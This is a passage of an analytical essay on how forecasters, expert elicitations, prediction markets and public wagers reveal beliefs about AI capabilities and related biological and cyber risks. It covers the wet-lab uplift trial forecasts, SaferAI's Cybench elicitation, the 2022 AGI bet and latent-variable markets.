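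Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians, and Hong and colleagues give the success rates they had assumed when they planned the size of the trial:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
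|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption behind the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues consider this ordering robust because it held in more than 75% of their resamples of the data. There is still a fair chance that it was luck, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

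The actual percentages represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77. If 27% of novices could succeed with a language model's help, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes would be about one in a million, so anyone who believed that should have abandoned the belief. But the trial provides much less evidence about how much the models helped. With so few successes in either group, the ratio of the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A forecaster who had expected novices to do badly, but twice as well with AI, therefore had little reason to change her estimate of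 how much AI helps.

Participants' opinions of the models also changed between the second and eighth weeks. Those with access to the language models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. The second group had seen new evidence only about how hard the tasks were, not about the models.

### Stated and actual revisions

Parry and colleagues could compare how people said they would respond to results with how they did respond. They asked the panel for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, then for the same risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, had various results:

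| Success rate in an imagined repeat | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with language models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The panel treated the trial as a sign of danger. It judged that an increase from 5% to 25% in the success rate with language models would multiply the risk by 2.3.

The median respondent had expected a 27% success rate with language models, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the results. The median risk forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, or by a factor of 1.5. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Measured by ratios, the median moved about half as far as expected from the hypothetical answers. This shortfall is close to the one that Biswas and colleagues found among people working with a simulated AI.

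There are some good reasons for the smaller change. The hypothetical trial used models from 2026, which would be better evidence about 2028 than models from mid-2025 are. The real trial also left the models' relative benefit uncertain, whereas a respondent would see the hypothetical 25% against 5% as a clear effect. Respondents also cut their forecasts of how many novices could complete a longer laboratory procedure, a question closer to the trial, by notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak. We should expect this if they think an outbreak depends on many things besides laboratory skill.

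The panel's figure for today is harder to reconcile with its conditional forecasts. If forecasters expected about 27% of novices to succeed with the models of 2025, and at least as many with newer ones, their overall risk estimate should have been around the 0.7% they attached to a success rate of 25%. It was 0.3%, the figure they attached to a poor result. After the trial, they expected a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat and put the risk at 0.2%, lower than any of the three conditional figures. Medians and rounding may explain part of this, and some forecasters may have changed their conditional forecasts between the surveys. Forecasters may also answer "How likely is an outbreak?" from a general sense of how rare outbreaks are, and think about AI only when a question mentions it.

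Comparing the two studies gives another sign of this. When the institute questioned the second panel, o3 had already matched the virologists. If the panel had shared the earlier experts' view that such a match implied a risk of 1.5%, its starting estimate should have been about that high. It was 0.3%, the same as that of the experts who thought the match was years away, even though the second panel's definition of an outbreak was somewhat broader. This isn't a clean test, because the panels had different members and some of the second may not have heard about o3. Still, it suggests that experts are more willing to say a hypothetical result would raise the risk fivefold than to raise their own estimates that much after a real one.

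The second panel's forecasts also became much more alike after the trial's results. Beforehand, the middle half of forecasts had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so an official shouldn't treat their later agreement as 65 independent judgements.

The forecasters who best predicted the trial did not view the danger very differently from the others. The median risk estimate among the 15 most accurate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and eight of them didn't change their forecasts at all.

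### Errors in opposite directions

The first panel greatly underestimated how well AI would do on the written test, and the second greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory. These errors are compatible because a written test score and a novice's success in the laboratory measure different things.

To predict the score, the experts had to judge how fast models would improve. Some may have assumed that a test top virologists find hard would also be hard for a model, just as laypeople expected ChatGPT to fail the mathematics problems that people fail. To predict the trial, the second panel had to judge novices as well as models. It also overestimated the group without language models, predicting 12% when the result was 6.6%, and that part of the error can't have come from opinions about AI.

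The virology experts overestimated the novices most. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how much a beginner doesn't know, but there were only 17 experts, so the evidence is weak. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found across 100 projects that forecasters also overestimated treatment effects on average, and that expertise in the field didn't make them more accurate.

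Hong and colleagues suggest why a high test score might not translate into help for a novice. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language. They can also recognize a wrong answer and work out what to ask next, which novices often can't do. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for one to look at. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Here the users, rather than the testers, elicited the models' capabilities poorly, and more skilled novices might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

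Later models may have helped more. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the median forecaster surveyed gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and judges that GPT-5.2 meets the standard for "high". That model came out after the trial, so the trial's finding and Epoch AI's could both be right. But a forecaster could also be good at predicting ratings and bad at predicting trial results, or the reverse, because a rating is a company's judgement about its own model, whereas the trial counted people who succeeded.

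If experts expect high scores too late and overestimate the danger those scores signal, the two errors partly cancel out in their overall risk estimate. A low chance of a match combined with a high risk after it can produce the same 0.3% total as a match that has already happened and adds little risk. An official looking only at the total would not notice either error.

### Benchmark tasks and the chance of a successful attack

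Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, asked experts about one step towards harm instead of the harm itself. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used Cybench, a set of problems from cybersecurity competitions, which measures each problem's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers showed experts five problems in order of difficulty, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts supposed that it was the hardest problem a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed at one step of an attack on a large company.

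The experts were given a baseline 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The experts' answers implied a 30–35% chance with the language models of the time. With a model that could solve the hardest problems in the benchmark, the implied chance ranged from 40% to 65%.

The exercise was small. Eleven experts agreed to take part and seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood it. But the disagreement among the rest is instructive. The experts worked in two separate groups, each of which discussed every problem before its members gave a final answer. The average final answers for the first four problems, including everyone who gave one, were:

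| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

By the fourth problem, group A had added 33 points to the baseline and group B only eight. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition problems are tidy and isolated while real attacks are messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups assumed the same results for the model but disagreed about what followed from them. Murray and colleagues call this disagreement the *inference gap*.

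The literature offers no more direct measurement of the weight people give to a test, but this one may partly reflect the group discussions. One member of group B first gave 75% for the easiest problem, then 30% after hearing the others. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, as intended. But discussion can also bring the answers of people who disagree closer together, and two groups that happen to hear different arguments first may end up with different answers. Some experts also felt inclined to raise their answers each time just because the problems were getting harder.

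The wording also left open whether the model could solve the problem once or every time, and whether it needed several attempts, so experts answered with different assumptions. Some doubted that human solution time measured difficulty, since a problem can take hours because it is tedious. Group A's average fell from the second problem to the third, although the third took people three times as long, because two members gave lower answers for it. One of them thought the third problem was more tedious but required less creativity.

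Two features of the design limit what a researcher can infer from the answers about anyone's beliefs. The baseline came from other people, so an expert who thought it should be 10% had to decide whether to correct or accept it. Nobody had to say how likely a model was to solve each problem, so the researcher also can't apply the coherence condition.

To use such answers later, an analyst has to convert a model's published score into "the hardest problem it can solve". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study to SaferAI's later work, does this by assuming that a model solves problems in order of human difficulty. It takes a score equivalent to 20 of 42 problems, or 48%, and looks up the hardest problem in the easiest 48%, which took people less than 21 minutes. Five of the 42 problems were missing from the score, and the study counts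 them as failures. It calls this treatment of missing problems conservative, but that is true only for the model's ability, because the same treatment lowers the estimated danger.

### One question or a chain of steps

SaferAI has since extended this approach to whole scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate annual harm as a product:

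number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

They break the chance of success into steps, ask experts how each factor changes with a model's benchmark results, and combine the answers by simulation. They contrast this with work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who estimate directly how much a hypothetical test result would change the probability of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's studies also ask about the harm directly.

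The argument for steps is that people can think more clearly about a small question than a vast one. A cybersecurity expert knows something about how often criminals fail at a particular stage, but she has no experience of the total damage that AI will do next year. Steps also show where people disagree. In the pilot, the researchers learned that the two groups differed over what competition problems measure, while a question about total damage would have shown only that their totals differed. And when a new model comes out, the analyst can get a new estimate without consulting the experts again.

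But small errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An expert who puts each step at 0.6 instead of 0.5 arrives at nearly 8%, about two and a half times the correct figure, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. Steps can also depend on each other. If the same skill decides two steps that each succeed half the time, attackers complete both half the time, not a quarter of the time. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues dealt with this by asking for the chance of success *given* that the attackers had completed the earlier steps. The expert then has to picture only the groups that would have got that far, who are probably more skilled than average, and this is easy to forget.

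A chain of separately estimated steps also covers only the scenarios somebody has thought of. Murray, Barrett and colleagues choose scenarios to represent the range of attackers, targets and methods, but a forecaster who answers a direct question can allow for routes that nobody has described, though she may do so badly. The rarity of past catastrophes gives her some guide to the total risk, which people can overlook when they estimate each step separately.

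The chain is also an imperfect way to find out what someone believes, because an expert can answer every step honestly and still not believe the product of her answers, which she may never have seen. The researcher could show her the product and ask whether she accepts it. If she answered 0.3% to the direct question but her steps imply 3%, she has to give up at least one of her answers, and it would be useful to know which. Asking the same people both kinds of question therefore seems better than choosing between them.

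Because so few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, SaferAI also uses language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts. The models' estimates may be useful for assessing risk, but they aren't anyone's credences. SaferAI's method also consists almost entirely of conditional questions, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around November 2025.

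### How well people have forecast benchmark scores

The first half of the pair, what a test will show, is easier to check than the second. Epoch AI's survey took in 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. They forecast the best scores that AI models would reach by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
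| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

That is a good record apart from Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI thinks one reason for the Cybench error was that many forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. If so, a low forecast didn't necessarily mean a low opinion of the models. A forecaster who is 80% sure that a model could score above 80%, but sees only a 50% chance that any company would publish such a score, should forecast a 40% chance of seeing one. A researcher who ignored the forecaster's doubts about publication would conclude that she was half as confident in the models as she is.

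More traditional experts have done worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, nuclear war and other dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

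The institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 14% on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so a couple of lucky answers would have made a large difference.)

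In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

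*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who is on the institute's panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most members expected, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey. According to Alexander, leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

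Todd blames some of these errors on how people extrapolate. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's own forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also points out that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so people who expect scores to rise by a steady number of points will predict too slow a rise.

Under the coherence condition, a forecaster who underestimates what models can do will also give a lower estimate of the danger, if she thinks more capable models raise the risk. Someone who thought a match with the virologists had a 5% chance, and put the risk at 1.5% with it and 0.24% without it, would put the overall risk at 0.3%. If she had known that the match was certain, the same conditional forecasts would have given 1.5%. An official can correct for this by replacing the forecast of the test result with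 the actual result, but the estimate then depends entirely on the conditional forecast, and the experts' record on benchmarks doesn't show whether that forecast is accurate. A year without an epidemic in 2028 would barely help to decide between the two estimates, because someone who puts the annual risk at 0.3% gives that outcome a 99.7% probability and someone who puts it at 1.5% gives it 98.5%.

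## Markets and public wagers on AI test results

A research institute asked the experts on those panels for their forecasts, whereas anyone willing to bet money can express an opinion through a prediction market. People trade tickets that each pay $1 if some event happens, such as a model passing a test, and observers commonly read the price as a probability. If a ticket on a pass costs $0.31, the traders' average credence in a pass may or may not be 0.31, depending on how much each of them bets.

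### What a price says about the traders

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out the price when every trader has a fixed budget, takes the price as given and cares only about expected money. If a pass ticket costs $0.31, traders whose credence in a pass is above 0.31 spend their whole budgets on pass tickets, and those whose credence is below 0.31 spend theirs on failure tickets, which cost $0.69. There must be as many failure tickets as pass tickets, since each pair costs $1 and pays out $1. So 31% of the money must be on a pass, and if traders' budgets are unrelated to their credences, 31% of traders must have a credence above 0.31.

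The price gives no other information about their beliefs. The average credence is lowest, at 0.31 × 0.31 or about 0.10, if 69% of the traders are certain of a failure and the rest have credences barely above 0.31. It is highest, at 0.69 × 0.31 + 0.31 or about 0.52, if 69% have credences just below 0.31 and the rest are certain of a pass. In general, at a price π the average lies between π² and 2π − π². At a price of $0.05 it lies between 0.0025 and 0.0975. This range is narrower but still includes 0.05, the credence at which cheap safeguards became worthwhile in the earlier example.

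The uncertainty also applies to traders' beliefs about the capability. If all the traders accept the likelihoods of the first example, 0.8 and 0.1, then at a price of $0.31 their average credence in the capability could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.52. An official therefore could not tell whether the average trader would want to delay the release.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that these wide bounds come from an extreme assumption about risk. Their main model gives traders logarithmic utility, which makes them risk-averse. Someone with wealth y and credence q then buys

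x = y(q − π)/[π(1 − π)]

tickets, or sells if the number is negative. With $100, a credence of 0.5 and a price of $0.31, she buys about 89 tickets for $28, where Manski's trader would spend the full $100. Her purchases rise in a straight line with her credence, and purchases and sales must balance, so the price equals the traders' average credence. The two extreme groups that both produce a price of $0.31 in Manski's market would produce prices of about $0.10 and $0.52 in this one.

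The result requires traders' wealth to be unrelated to their opinions. Otherwise the price is an average of those opinions weighted by wealth. The result also requires that the event affect traders' wealth only through their bets, which rules out traders who own shares in the developer.

For other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated how far the price differs from the average credence. When credences were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the gap was usually no more than one point. It grew as traders disagreed more, and it was largest near 0 and 1. They also examined the 2004 American presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a ticket on George W. Bush cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than his opponent. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average credence consistent with both figures was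 close to 0.55.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's reply is convincing for elections, where prices are often near the middle and most people have seen the same polls. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, where many of the relevant probabilities are close to zero and opinions are far apart, as the second expert panel's first forecasts showed. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that prices may stray further from the average belief when beliefs are very dispersed or fall into two camps.

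Traders also learn from the price. Manski shows that if they all move their credences partway towards it, the price doesn't change. In the lowest case above, traders who moved halfway would raise their average credence from 0.10 to 0.20 without changing the price.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper a red herring, because defenders of markets claimed only that the price predicts the event well. That is a fair defence of a market's accuracy, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the traders believe, since a price can be an excellent forecast even if no trader assigns that probability to the event.

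### Markets on AI models

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known platforms, together handle tens of billions of dollars in trades each month, according to Parisi in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*. That total covers everything from politics to celebrities' hair colour, so it is a poor guide to how much money is behind the price on any one AI question. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* describes Polymarket traders as overwhelmingly backing Anthropic to lead the AI field in 2026.

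A bet on a ranking is a poor measure of what people think a model can do. A bet on Anthropic gains value if Anthropic's models improve or if a rival's launch is delayed. Two traders could agree that Anthropic has a 90% chance of finishing first while one thinks every leading model is dangerous and the other thinks none is. What traders are forecasting also depends on the settlement rule. If the bet is settled by a leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer, traders are forecasting popularity. If only public models count, a trader who believes a company has a stronger unreleased model must also guess when the company will release it.

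A ticket on a stated score, such as 80% on a named benchmark by a given date, is closer to what the researcher needs. But its price could be the same $0.31 whether the traders are all like Dora, who thinks the model is probably harmless but the test is easy to pass, or all like Farah, who thinks the model is probably dangerous but the test is hard to pass.

### Traders with inside knowledge

Some traders have inside information. In early 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that the company did not disclose the employee's name or trades, and that its policies forbid such trading.

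Other trades looked suspicious too. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that seemed to draw on knowledge from inside OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora, according to Gizmodo. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Good timing alone doesn't prove inside knowledge, since when many people bet, some will guess well by chance. These bets were on launches rather than test results, although an employee who knows a release date may well know the scores.

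American prosecutors now treat insider trading on prediction markets as a crime. In May 2026 they charged a Google software engineer with using an internal tool to look up the company's most popular searches of 2025 and making more than $1.2 million from bets on them, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. An employee who bet on an unpublished evaluation of an AI model would be doing something very similar. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Kalshi bars anyone with "any influence, directly or indirectly" on the outcome from trading, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's account of three cases Kalshi brought against political candidates. In a market on a model's test results,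 that rule would exclude the testers, who could change the results as well as predict them.

Trading by insiders makes a market price a better forecast of a test result but a worse measure of what the public believes. Suppose outsiders hold 90% of the money in a market and have an average credence of 0.20 that a model will pass, while an employee who has seen it pass holds the other 10%. In the logarithmic model, the price is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28. This price is more useful to an official who wants to predict the result, but it is too high for a researcher who wants to know what the published evidence has led people to believe. The researcher can't correct it without knowing the employee's share of the money.

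The record of past trades may not be enough to tell whether an event will happen. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026) models a market in which informed traders, manipulators and people trading at random all move the price. In this model, an analyst who sees only prices and volumes, and makes no assumption about which way each group pushes the price, can explain the same history equally well whether or not the event will happen.

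### The 2022 wager on short timelines

Public bets between named people avoid some of these problems, because everyone can see who took which side and on what terms. In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong put more than 30% on the possibility that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Nobody could have settled a bet on "extremely dangerous", so they listed seven milestones instead. Barnett later went through the list again and was harsh about most of it:

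| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing | The existing trend would get there easily |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
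| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Faulty programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Still looked like a sound prediction |
| Tesla cars that make under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

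Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of the seven came true in time. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and three-to-one odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 deadline.

Someone can bet against fast AI progress while still thinking it likely. When the bets were made, Barnett thought the chance of losing the 2030 bet was above 50%. At three-to-one odds, the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of winning above 25%.

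The link to dangerous AI was looser still. Consider a woman who agrees with the original post and gives a 0.3 chance that dangerous AI is close. She thinks at least two milestones will be met by 2030 with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.5 if it isn't. Her credence that Helm-Burger's side will win is therefore 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62, below the 0.75 she needs, so she refuses. Someone else gives only a 0.05 chance that dangerous AI is close, but thinks the milestones will be met with probability 0.8 even if it isn't. His credence is about 0.81, so he accepts. A reader made the first half of this point at the time, objecting that the offer didn't contradict the claim it was answering. The original post, which its writer later retracted, had described a hypothetical AI that was superb at writing software but still couldn't drive or wash dishes.

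The sceptics lost the bets. Within months of the bets, Google's Minerva model solved more than half of the MATH problems. Barnett then downloaded the problems, found many of them simple, and put the chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the first deadline.

The early concessions did not mean that the conditions for settlement had been met. In the days before conceding, Barnett had pointed out that OpenAI's new GPT-4 might not meet even the MMLU condition, which required over 80% on every task, not just on average. The concession reflected a changed forecast, since Barnett now expected to lose eventually, and some weariness at the prospect of years of people declaring victory early.

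One reader thought Barnett should now accept the original claim about dangerous AI, but Barnett disagreed. Over two years, Barnett's median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Regulation or war could delay that transformation until long after AI does very well on the exams. SaferAI's two groups of cybersecurity experts had the same kind of disagreement.

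### What a refusal to bet shows

Few people took the offer, and one reader wondered whether those who talked about short timelines really believed in them. Barnett replied that few had noticed how easy some of the milestones were. People can also decline a bet for many other reasons.

For someone offered Helm-Burger's side, each reason changes the credence she needs before accepting:

| Circumstances | Accepts if her credence in winning is above |
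|---|---|
| Only the stakes matter | 0.75 |
| A 20% chance that a dispute will cancel a bet she has won | 0.79 |
| Accepting improves her reputation by an amount worth $200 to her | 0.65 |
| She must set the $1,500 aside and could earn 5% a year on it | No credence is high enough |

The last row follows because $1,500 invested at 5% would grow to almost $2,200 by 2030, while winning the bet would leave her with only $2,000. Barnett and Besiroglu saw that distant deadlines weaken the incentive to bet, so they offered to replace the bet with a series of two-year contracts. Readers suggested that the sceptics pay first, as Caplan had done with Yudkowsky, but someone who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere has no reason to accept those terms either.

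Disputes were a serious worry even with terms this detailed. Readers asked whether a "no calculator" rule makes sense for software, why only Tesla's cars should count, and whether anyone would film enough dishwashing to prove the error rate. One reader willing to take the 2030 bet wanted it to lapse if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When someone asked whether holding GPT-4 back for months of testing counted as a deliberate slowdown by OpenAI, the reader who had proposed the condition wasn't sure.

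Concern for reputation can lead people to bet or deter them from betting. One person willing to bet said the money hardly mattered and the aim was to show that the beliefs were serious. Barnett feared losing credibility over a bet that had only ever seemed slightly favourable. Others agreed with one side but didn't want to gamble, or arrived after the places were taken.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher knows how readily the person bets. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.50 to her credence being above 0.75, and is sure she would refuse the bet if it weren't. If people with high credences accept such offers only 5% of the time, her refusal lowers his probability to 0.49. If she is a keen bettor who would accept 80% of the time when her credence is high, her refusal lowers it to 0.17.

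### Markets in a hidden variable

The bet counted its seven milestones equally and ignored how they were related. *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, more ambitiously proposes having people trade on the hidden quantity itself. Its example is whether AI can program better than people. Four questions bear on this: whether AI beats the best people on a benchmark, whether it wins a programming competition, whether the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares that it has overtaken people, and whether the number of human software engineers falls by half. Separate markets would give four forecasts but wouldn't show whether traders expect the events to happen together or independently.

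The proposed market adds a variable Y, which represents programming ability and which nobody ever observes. The version tailcalled built uses item response theory, a method that places test-takers and questions on the same scale.

1. The market starts with a bell curve f(y) over the possible values of Y.
2. Each question gets an S-shaped curve for the probability of a "yes" at each value of Y. Traders set it by saying how likely a "yes" is when Y is high and when it is low.
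3. The market assumes that, once Y is fixed, the answers are independent. The probability of any combination of answers x₁, …, xₙ is then

∫ f(y) P(x₁ | y) … P(xₙ | y) dy.

4. A trader bets by moving the bell curve, narrowing it, or changing the curve for one question.
5. After all the questions have settled, she receives the logarithm of the probability that her version gave to the actual combination, minus the logarithm of the probability before her trade.

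An invented example with three tests of a new model shows what traders could express. The market gives each test a 50% chance of a pass, rising to 84% if Y is one standard deviation above average and falling to 16% if it is one below. Gina thinks the model is more able than the market does and moves the whole bell curve up by one standard deviation. Hugo leaves every single test at 50% but thinks the results are unrelated. Each trades against the opening market:

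| Result | Market's probability | Gina's | Gina's payment | Hugo's | Hugo's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 0.250 | 0.552 | +0.79 | 0.125 | −0.69 |
| Fails only test 3 | 0.083 | 0.082 | −0.02 | 0.125 | +0.41 |
| Passes only test 1 | 0.083 | 0.045 | −0.62 | 0.125 | +0.41 |
| Fails all three | 0.250 | 0.068 | −1.30 | 0.125 | −0.69 |

Hugo could not have made this bet with separate tickets on the three tests, because he agrees with all three prices. A researcher can learn from the trade that Hugo doesn't think the tests measure the same thing, which helps work out what he would infer from a pass.

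But the payments depend only on the probabilities of observable results, so the limit that Azrieli and colleagues proved still applies. Two traders who expect the same combinations of results earn the same from every trade, whatever they think Y is. In effect, Y is whatever makes the answers rise and fall together. If the model might refuse all three tests for the same reason, its willingness to answer is part of Y, and a high Y isn't quite the same as high capability. Questions that could fail for different reasons would make a better market. The proposal recommends at least three questions, because two imperfectly related questions don't determine which of them follows Y more closely.

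A reader who discussed building a prototype for the platform Manifold was very sceptical. The reader thought the model was too simple for real situations such as the war in Ukraine and would add little to an ordinary set of markets, some of them conditional on others. The reader expected most of the predictive power to come from people betting directly on the hidden variable, Y. The proposal's author largely agreed, but replied that the model was meant to give people an objective way to earn or lose money on their judgements about Y when Y has no objective definition, rather than to calculate Y automatically from the other prices.

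The reply answers the objection that the model adds no information, since the model only needs to score the information that traders bring. But a badly chosen model will score that information badly. If Gina thinks in terms of two separate skills, she has to express her opinion as a single bell curve, and the researcher will read the result as a belief she doesn't hold. The author later preferred a version with a short list of distinct scenarios instead of a continuous scale, partly because people find it easier to understand.

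Traders would also have to be willing to use it. Another reader noted that many dull questions on the forecasting site Metaculus attract fewer than a few dozen predictions, and that these markets would take more effort. tailcalled built a working demonstration and offered up to $10,000 for help getting a platform to adopt the idea. In a review written by early 2025, the author was less enthusiastic about the proposal but still curious to see what would happen "if this ever gets implemented".

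## Testing whether an elicited number is the credence held

The experimenters in the urn study could check students' reports against the right answer because they had told the students what it was. A researcher who asks an expert how likely a model is to pass a test for a dangerous capability has no such answer. He can only look for signs that the number she gives isn't her credence. He can check whether it fits her other answers, whether she gives the same number when asked again, whether other methods produce it too, and whether it explains what she does.

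### Coherence, repetition and agreement between methods

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.31 chance that a model will pass one test and a 0.40 chance that it will pass both that test and another. If the forecaster's credences obey the laws of probability, at least one of these numbers isn't a credence they hold. But people's sincere judgments often break those laws. *The samplr package* reviews experiments in which people judged "A and B" more likely than A alone, or gave an event a lower probability when the question listed unlikely examples of it. Incoherent answers may therefore be accurate reports of incoherent credences. Coherent answers can also be dishonest, since someone who falsely reports 0.9 for a pass can easily report 0.1 for a failure.

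Repeating the question tests whether an answer is stable. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, had people choose one of four boxes, with a prize of €7 if a randomly selected earlier participant had chosen a different one. After choosing, they stated the probability that the earlier participant had picked each box, then did so again seven seconds later with no new information. Over six rounds, the 58 participants changed which box they considered least likely 43% of the time. When asking the second time, the experimenters mentioned that they were interested in whether estimates change, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs.

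People who give the same answer twice may just be remembering the first one. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* describes ways to disguise a repeated question, such as telling a different story with the same structure, or asking for the chance that something is absent and subtracting the answer from 1. Even then, someone who always reports 30% when they believe 20% will give stable answers that misstate their credence.

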